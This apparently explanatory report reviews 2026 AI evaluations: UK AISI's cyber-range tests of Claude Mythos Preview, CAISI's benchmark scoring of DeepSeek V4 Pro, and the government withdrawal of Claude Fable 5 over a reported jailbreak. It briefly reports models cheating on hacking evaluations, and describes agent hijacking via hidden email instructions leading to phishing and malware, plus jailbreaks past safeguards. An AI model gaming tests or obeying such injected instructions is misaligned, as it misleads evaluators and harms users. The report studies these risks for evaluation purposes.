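With that record, UK AISI could describe the capture-the-flag results as continued improvement and the range results as a significant step up. Nobody could have drawn that distinction from Anthropic's announcement. However, the test conditions varied across the record. Older models did not always get the same number of attempts, and two of them ran The Last Ones with a tenth of the token budget.

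UK AISI was also frank about how far its ranges were from a real target:

- They had no active defenders, and lacked defensive software that real networks often have.
- The model paid no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts.
- The testers supplied the initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests also did not address Anthropic's most famous claim, that the model had found thousands of new flaws in real software, because the designers of a range plant its vulnerabilities themselves.

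### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but models with quite different true rates could easily produce the same result. If the attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the probability of exactly *k* successes in ten is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The exact 95% interval starts at the value of *p* for which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. It ends at the value for which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Those values are about 7% and 65%.

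The test showed that Mythos Preview could take over this network, but gave only a vague idea of how often it would succeed. This matters less to a defender than it seems, because an attacker can keep trying.

Luck matters more when comparing models. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts with the full budget and finished none. If the two models were equally good and had three successes between them, Mythos Preview would get all three by luck about 10% of the time. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is better evidence of a real difference because it uses the progress made in every attempt. None of these calculations accounts for the chance that a model might do better or worse on a different network.

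### Opposite headlines from one set of results

The Decoder put the successful takeover in its headline. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* led with the institute's advice on patching and access controls, and reported that the model solved the range in "only three out of 10 attempts". Both stories include UK AISI's caveats, and either one, read to the end, gives a roughly accurate picture.

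Two other outlets misstated the finding itself. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* (2026) begins by saying that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". UK AISI had not tested the model on hardened networks, so it had not found this. The article quotes the institute correctly further down.

FedScoop's *Fed needs to be proactive on cyber risks from AI models* (2026), which covered a Senate hearing on 21 April, quoted only half of a sentence by UK AISI about the model's ability to carry out multi-stage attacks, and presented it as a concern of cybersecurity experts. It left out the half in which UK AISI explained that the testers had directed the model to attack and given it network access.

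In May, Reuters reported that early fears about Mythos were looking overstated, in a story that Insurance Journal reprinted as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). But the same month, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* described the model's best results yet. The two stories are compatible, because the practitioners who spoke to Reuters mostly accepted that the model was an advance but doubted that it would soon let criminals do things they couldn't do before.

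### The May retest

The newer results came from a later checkpoint, a snapshot of the same model after more training. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. The table gives the exact 95% interval for each count.

| Model and range | Completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
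| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The rise from three to six would not be convincing alone, because two equally good versions would show a gap at least that wide by chance more than a third of the time. The first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

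The retest also cleared up a misunderstanding. Some people had concluded that Mythos was nothing special because its first published scores were close to GPT-5.5's. Epoch AI points out that those scores came from an earlier version, while the Glasswing partners had the stronger one from 7 April onward. Testing before release gave UK AISI its results early, but the model it tested was weaker than the one Anthropic then distributed.

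### How fast hacking ability was doubling

UK AISI also tracks how fast time horizons for hacking are growing, at an 80% success rate and with 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The newer estimate implies almost sixfold growth in a year, compared with 2.8-fold under the earlier one.

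The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Other groups got similar figures in different ways. UK AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found hacking ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

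Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above even the faster trend. UK AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new, steeper trend. Its tasks could not settle the question because they were too short to measure Mythos Preview's upper limit. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

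Without the token cap, success rates were so high that UK AISI could not calculate horizons. The cap keeps the models comparable, but UK AISI later found that changing it also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. In July the institute reported finding models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which is another reason these figures may not be exact.

### What the later evidence settled

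In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and separated two abilities that the April argument had treated as one. For exploit development, it combined about 15 benchmarks, including UK AISI's, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Developers reported several of the scores themselves, but Anthropic's claim about exploit development has held up well.

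The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just given many organisations a large budget to search for flaws, and older models might have found many of them for the same money.

Curl, a heavily audited piece of networking software, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

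The security firm XBOW, which tested the model with a team of ten experts, was more impressed. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's tests, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. So Mythos Preview seems to have been better at finding flaws, but a defender could often make up the difference by running another model for longer.

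### Officials with the model, and officials without it

The American alarm came before any of UK AISI's results. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of the largest banks at the Treasury. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), they wanted to ensure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* adds that JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon was invited but could not attend.

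Bessent and Powell may have known more than the public did, since Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials. But the Treasury did not have access to it. PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a week later the department's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, was hoping to get access so that his staff could look for vulnerabilities. The request was awkward because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military use of its models, and Anthropic was fighting that decision in court.

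The Federal Reserve waited longer for access. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC story, reports that the Fed still did not have Mythos on 15 July, more than three months after it had helped warn the banks. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that day that he had been asking for a range of new models for the Fed and other institutions, but that "we are not the deciders as to who has access."

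Some American officials fared better. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing with Mythos had exposed flaws in the government's own classified systems. A central bank can learn from a published evaluation like UK AISI's that a model is dangerous, but the bank has to run a model on its own software to find out where it is exposed.

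The Fed could have begun fixing its vulnerabilities with other models, although they would have been less help in working out which flaws an attacker could exploit. CNBC said it was unclear whether the Fed could begin without Mythos, which seems too pessimistic. One researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking systems. The researcher added that Mythos could find more bugs with a weaker prompt, so it lowered the skill required.

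In May, the Fed and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites people familiar with the decision. According to Punchbowl News, when a member of Congress asked the federal bank regulators which banks had Mythos, or how many, they answered that they could not disclose it.

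Outside the United States, officials mostly had to ask for information. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and securities regulators from the G20 countries. Anthropic agreed, and gave the European Commission high-level briefings too. It also agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026). Antena 3's *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos, modelul AI al Anthropic* reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to get access to the model, both to let them compete on equal terms and to prevent misuse.

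Unlike some governments, Britain had tested the model through one of its own agencies. Philenews' *AI Mythos* describes the British government warning businesses that the latest tests showed hacking abilities improving faster than it had estimated. The Treasury and financial regulators urged firms in the City of London to take "active steps" against AI-driven attacks. This advice was ordinary, and officials without a testing body gave much the same. But the British government could cite its own test results, including the model's failures and the lack of defenders in the tests, while others had Anthropic's word and a briefing.

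Access widened in June, when Anthropic added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Glasswing. The same month, Anthropic had to switch off the successor model, Mythos 5, temporarily to comply with American export controls, so even organisations on the list could not count on keeping access. By November Warsh had Fed staff preparing contingency plans for AI outcomes ranging from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure, according to *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026).

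## DeepSeek V4 Pro: a developer's scores against a government's scores

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V4 Pro on 23 April 2026 and let anyone download its weights. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* describes the licence as highly permissive, at a time when other Chinese companies were moving away from open releases. Officials had spent that month asking for access to Claude Mythos Preview, but they didn't need to ask for access to V4 Pro. CAISI ran the model on rented data-centre chips and published its results on 1 May.

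According to CAISI, DeepSeek's own scores indicated that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. In CAISI's tests, it performed at the level of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sides had full use of the same model, so the disagreement came from which tests they chose and how they ran them.

### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with three American models and two Chinese ones on 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro came first on three, two in competitive programming and one in mathematics. It beat Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks that had scores for both, and many of its losses were tiny, such as 80.6% against 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

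DeepSeek published some results on which V4 Pro did poorly. The model came last of six on one very hard exam when all of them could use tools, and it scored 38% on Apex, a set of difficult mathematics problems, against 61% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to include, and its table has no hacking test or ARC-AGI puzzles. V4 Pro later did badly on both. DeepSeek may never have run these tests, or it may have run them and left out the results. Readers of the paper can't tell which, and this is the usual problem with benchmarks chosen by a model's developer.

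DeepSeek's written assessment was more modest than its table. It wrote that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". DeepSeek also tested the model on 30 private coding tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. V4 Pro solved 67% of them, compared with 47% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was about half a year old. On these tasks, which no other developer had seen, DeepSeek found a longer lag than the public benchmarks suggested.

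*DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month gap broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. ChinaTalk thought the gap felt longer than DeepSeek admitted. CAISI's report made the disagreement look larger than it is, because it compared its own estimate of eight months with the two months implied by DeepSeek's table and did not mention DeepSeek's estimate of three to six.

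### Three tests produce most of the gap

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and the last row is an overall ability score.

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
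| FrontierScience | Natural science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

In mathematics V4 Pro is within three points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three contests. In science it trails GPT-5.5 by five or six points and is about level with Opus 4.6. The large deficits are on three tests:

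- CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University.
- PortBench asks a model to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language. CAISI built it and keeps it private.
- ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning. CAISI used a set of its puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation does not publish.

In a rough calculation that averages the scores within each domain and then across the five domains, GPT-5.5 gets 83%, Opus 4.6 gets 71% and V4 Pro gets 63%. About 18 of the 20 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 come from those three tests. Without them, GPT-5.5 averages 89% across the three remaining domains, Opus 4.6 averages 85% and V4 Pro averages 84%. That puts V4 Pro almost level with Opus 4.6, as DeepSeek's table implied.

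The comparison with GPT-5 also suggests that CAISI's verdict depends largely on the harder tests. CAISI published scores for GPT-5 in late 2025, when it evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Four of those benchmarks were also in the V4 Pro evaluation, and V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all of them, by 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified and by three to five points on GPQA and two of the mathematics contests. CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations, but these four benchmarks alone would probably have put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5 rather than level with it.

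The verdict could still be right. A contest on which every model scores above 90% can show little difference between them, as was the case with MMLU by the time of GPT-5. OTIS-AIME also has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points. If the easy tests can no longer separate models, an evaluator has to rely on the ones that still can.

### Held-out tests and public ones

CAISI pointed out that its suite included non-public benchmarks. V4 Pro may have been trained on the public ones, or DeepSeek may have tuned it to their style of question. Either would make the public scores overstate its capabilities.

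The two software tests allow a partial check on whether V4 Pro had trained on public test problems, because SWE-bench Verified is public and PortBench is private. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, showed the same pattern, trailing Opus 4.6 by 6 points and 19 points. Either both models had trained on the public test, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

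V4 Pro's poor score on CTF-Archive-Diamond weakens the suspicion further, because that benchmark is public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report on another Chinese model, lists it as such. A model with uneven abilities would produce these results without any leaked questions, and V4 Pro seems to be very good at contest mathematics and much less good at long practical tasks and unfamiliar puzzles.

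### How CAISI turned answers into a score

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams of different difficulty. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally.

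The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels, and the ratio of their odds depends only on their difference in ability. CAISI scaled its scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points. That makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 times, as good. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are 4 divided by 12.5, or 0.32, and its chance of success is 0.32/1.32, or about 24%. (In July CAISI described the scale as a tenfold increase in the odds for every 400 points. That is slightly steeper and gives 22%.)

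On an easier task, which GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, the same calculation gives V4 Pro a success rate of 89%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 10 points on this task and 56 on the harder one. Nearly equal scores on an easy benchmark are thus weak evidence that two models are nearly equal in general.

The method also gives the hard tests extra influence. In this statistical model, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of solving the task. A task that V4 Pro solves half the time contributes 0.25, while one that it solves 97% of the time contributes about 0.03. Because hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark, even a simple weighting of the nine benchmarks in the table gives the three hard ones half the total, and their real influence is probably greater.

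The main weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so if the assumption held, it should score higher on nearly every benchmark, but it scores lower on four of the nine and much higher on three others. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives each model four abilities instead of one, on the grounds that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. Four abilities would describe V4 Pro better, but they would not give officials a single figure in months.

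### How the score became eight months

CAISI plotted each model's score against its release date, then drew one line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. In the July report, it defined the best models as those that beat every earlier model from the same country. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. The lines were roughly eight months apart, and GPT-5, the American model closest to V4 Pro, was also about eight months old.

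The margins of error on the scores add little uncertainty. If GPT-5 stood at about 800 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of 28 points equals about half a month of progress in either direction.

But a margin that narrow can't include the effect of choosing different benchmarks. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Judging who leads in AI requires a further generalization, from those kinds of questions to overall capability, and no error bar includes the uncertainty this adds.

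A forum post called *How far behind are open models?* measures lag directly from benchmark scores, without estimating ability. For a given score on a benchmark, it counts the months between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. The method is easy to follow, but it assumes that somebody ran all the important models on every benchmark. CAISI's approach can handle missing results, but it requires trusting the statistical model.

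The estimated lag also depends on which models count as the frontier. The May report compared the best publicly released models, which left out Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic two weeks before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. When CAISI included Mythos in July, it scored 90% on SWE-bench Verified, against 81% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for V4 Pro. The eight-month figure therefore measured China's lag behind what an ordinary customer could buy in April. Its lag behind the best American model in existence was probably longer.

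### How CAISI guarded against mistakes

CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests on which V4 Pro happened to do badly. This protects against the fault CAISI found in DeepSeek's table, but it protects less well against choosing tests on which Chinese models in general do badly, because CAISI had known since 2025 that DeepSeek's models were weakest at software and hacking.

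CAISI also changes its set of benchmarks between evaluations. None of the three decisive tests was among the eight benchmarks it listed for Kimi K2 Thinking in December. By July, it had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a new test of exploit development. Evaluators have good reason to replace tests that models have mastered. But CAISI calculated the eight-month lag from one particular set of benchmarks, so it would be risky to compare it with a lag calculated from another.

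CAISI's second check was of its own setup, since a downloaded model is easy to configure wrongly, which can lower its scores. Using DeepSeek's recommended settings, CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got 90%, close to the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported. This makes a basic error unlikely. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so it would not reveal a fault that appeared only when the model used tools over many steps, as it had to on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. However, the deficit was just as large on ARC-AGI-2, which does not involve that kind of work.

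The results on SWE-bench Verified leave a little room for doubt. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro, and CAISI measured 74%. Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 80.8% in DeepSeek's table to 79% in CAISI's. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than others', probably because of its instructions, agent software and token budget, but that doesn't explain why V4 Pro's score fell more than Opus 4.6's. DeepSeek ran V4 Pro in software it built itself, with up to 500 steps per task, which may have suited the model better. Chance may also have played a part, since the standard error on CAISI's figure was 2.8 points.

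The third safeguard was a common token budget. CAISI gave every model the same agent software and the same allowance of 500,000 tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. It weights the tokens, so text the model writes counts in full and text it reads counts for much less. Equal budgets make the comparison fair in one sense, but these are small next to the 50 million tokens UK AISI has used for hacking. A cheap model that thinks at length might also catch up somewhat if CAISI limited spending instead of tokens.

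Although V4 Pro is an open model, the comparison partly depended on privileged access. In July CAISI explained that it had tested GPT-5.5 and two Claude models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which the public can't do. The GPT-5.5 scores match those from May, so the safeguards were probably also off for the V4 Pro comparison. CAISI could test V4 Pro without DeepSeek's permission, but it needed American companies' help to measure the models that V4 Pro was behind.

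### Objections to the eight months

The complaint about secret tests dates from CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford wrote that private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce amount to advocacy. Hartford has a stake in the argument because he develops uncensored open models, but the objection is partly fair. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, but its July report gave only a short paragraph.

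But publishing the questions would spoil the test, and outsiders can check the results in more ways than the objection suggests. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to an independent foundation, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is public. Anyone with enough computing power can also download V4 Pro and test it on their own private questions, but they can't download the American models it was compared with.

Private questions may have favoured the American models slightly. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions, but it tested the American models through cloud services. The ARC Prize Foundation calls its puzzles "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them. CAISI considers the puzzles uncontaminated, and a leak would have to be large to explain a gap of 33 points.

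The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questioned CAISI's impartiality, saying that it "likely has its own political agenda". The article also contrasted CAISI's chart, in which the American lead grows over time, with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the lead stays about the same. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, also interpreted CAISI's result as a widening gap. The text of CAISI's report makes a weaker claim than the chart, stating only that the American frontier tends to be roughly eight months ahead.

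CAISI has an interest in the result, since part of its job is to promote American leadership. The best evidence that it didn't rig the test is that its report includes findings an American official would not have wanted. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and found it cheap.

Some public leaderboards show the two countries almost level, and the arithmetic above explains much of this. A lead of two or three points can represent many months of progress if most of the questions are easy for both countries' models. In CAISI's own data, GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro tied on one mathematics contest but were 39 points apart at hacking. An official who needs a model for routine technical questions could reasonably care more about the mathematics result, while the hacking result is more relevant to one who is worried about attacks on power stations.

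The cost comparison deserves more criticism than it got. CAISI looked for American models that were not much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models had solved, and left out PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons.

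It concluded from this that V4 Pro was more cost efficient than "other models of similar capability", which is a broad claim to base on one rival. It did not compare V4 Pro with other Chinese models, which many buyers would also consider. The result also depends heavily on the kind of work. V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for each token of fresh input, but only a fifth as much for each token stored from earlier in the job, which makes it relatively cheaper on long tasks where an agent keeps rereading the same files.

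### The 2025 report

CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, was much more openly political. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software and hacking. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted."

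Much of the report was about security. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

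Hartford replied that none of this showed a backdoor or stolen data, and that a downloaded model sends nothing to China. Both points are sound, and CAISI didn't claim otherwise in its listed findings. Hartford's complaint that CAISI tested no other open models is less convincing, because one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open. But Hartford was right that CAISI didn't test Llama or Mistral, which makes it hard to tell how much of the weakness was particular to DeepSeek and how much was common among open models.

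Hijacking is a danger to any business that lets a DeepSeek agent read its email, no matter who hosts the model. Resistance to jailbreaks matters less for an open model, because a determined user can remove its safeguards altogether, as CAISI acknowledged in 2026. The May report on V4 Pro covered neither hijacking nor jailbreaks, although the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the model's safeguards separately.

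CAISI's 2025 and 2026 reports reached opposite results on cost. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, did the same work as DeepSeek's best model for 35% less on average. In the 2026 report, DeepSeek was usually cheaper. If CAISI had only wanted to discourage people from using Chinese models, it would have had good reason to leave out the 2026 comparison.

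Politicians found the 2025 report useful straight away. Axios quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. He already supported the ban, and the report gave him an argument for it. The case for such a ban rests mainly on where the data goes and how easily an attacker can hijack the model. Whether the model's capabilities lag by two months or eight has little bearing on either.

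In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd cited the V4 Pro evaluation in a letter to two senior officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House was reining in the centre. Budd called the evaluation an example of CAISI's leading role in publicly comparing Chinese and American models, and asked the officials to let the centre publish its research where possible.

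Less than two weeks later, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, this time printing the developer's claims next to its own findings. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. CAISI also scored hacking separately, whereas it had given officials only a single overall lag for V4 Pro. On hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and was only about four months behind.

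DeepSeek went on publishing favourable scores. In September, Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that early outside tests of its next model suggested good value for money but no clear lead in intelligence. But the company also began paying for scrutiny. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, which evaluates the safety of an updated V4 Pro. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, agreed its fee in advance, and gave DeepSeek no right to review or veto the findings.

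## Claude Fable 5: a public model withdrawn over one report

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards to block dangerous work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and it went only to a small number of trusted organisations, starting with members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in the system card that it split the release because of the model's powerful capabilities.

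Three days later the US government restricted both versions, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The public has not seen the main evidence against Fable 5, a report by Amazon researchers, whereas anyone could read and dispute CAISI's case against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### From release to shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak while testing Fable and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other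 companies.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic did not do so, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. American export rules count giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.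 On its face, the licence requirement also covered the staff of UK AISI, who had been testing Fable's safeguards just before the launch.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This version had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because Anthropic knew who would be using it. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

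### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had got past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei declined (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, quotes his complaint that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety."

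In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), an unnamed White House official said the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". The story also reports that Bessent told Amodei on a call that he was making a "bad decision". Another unnamed official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

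Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, released on the night of the shutdown, said that the letter had not specified the national security concern and that the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. People close to Anthropic told reporters that it had notified the government of the launch several times without hearing an objection, and that it never refused to fix anything. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company claimed that the government had explicitly approved the release.

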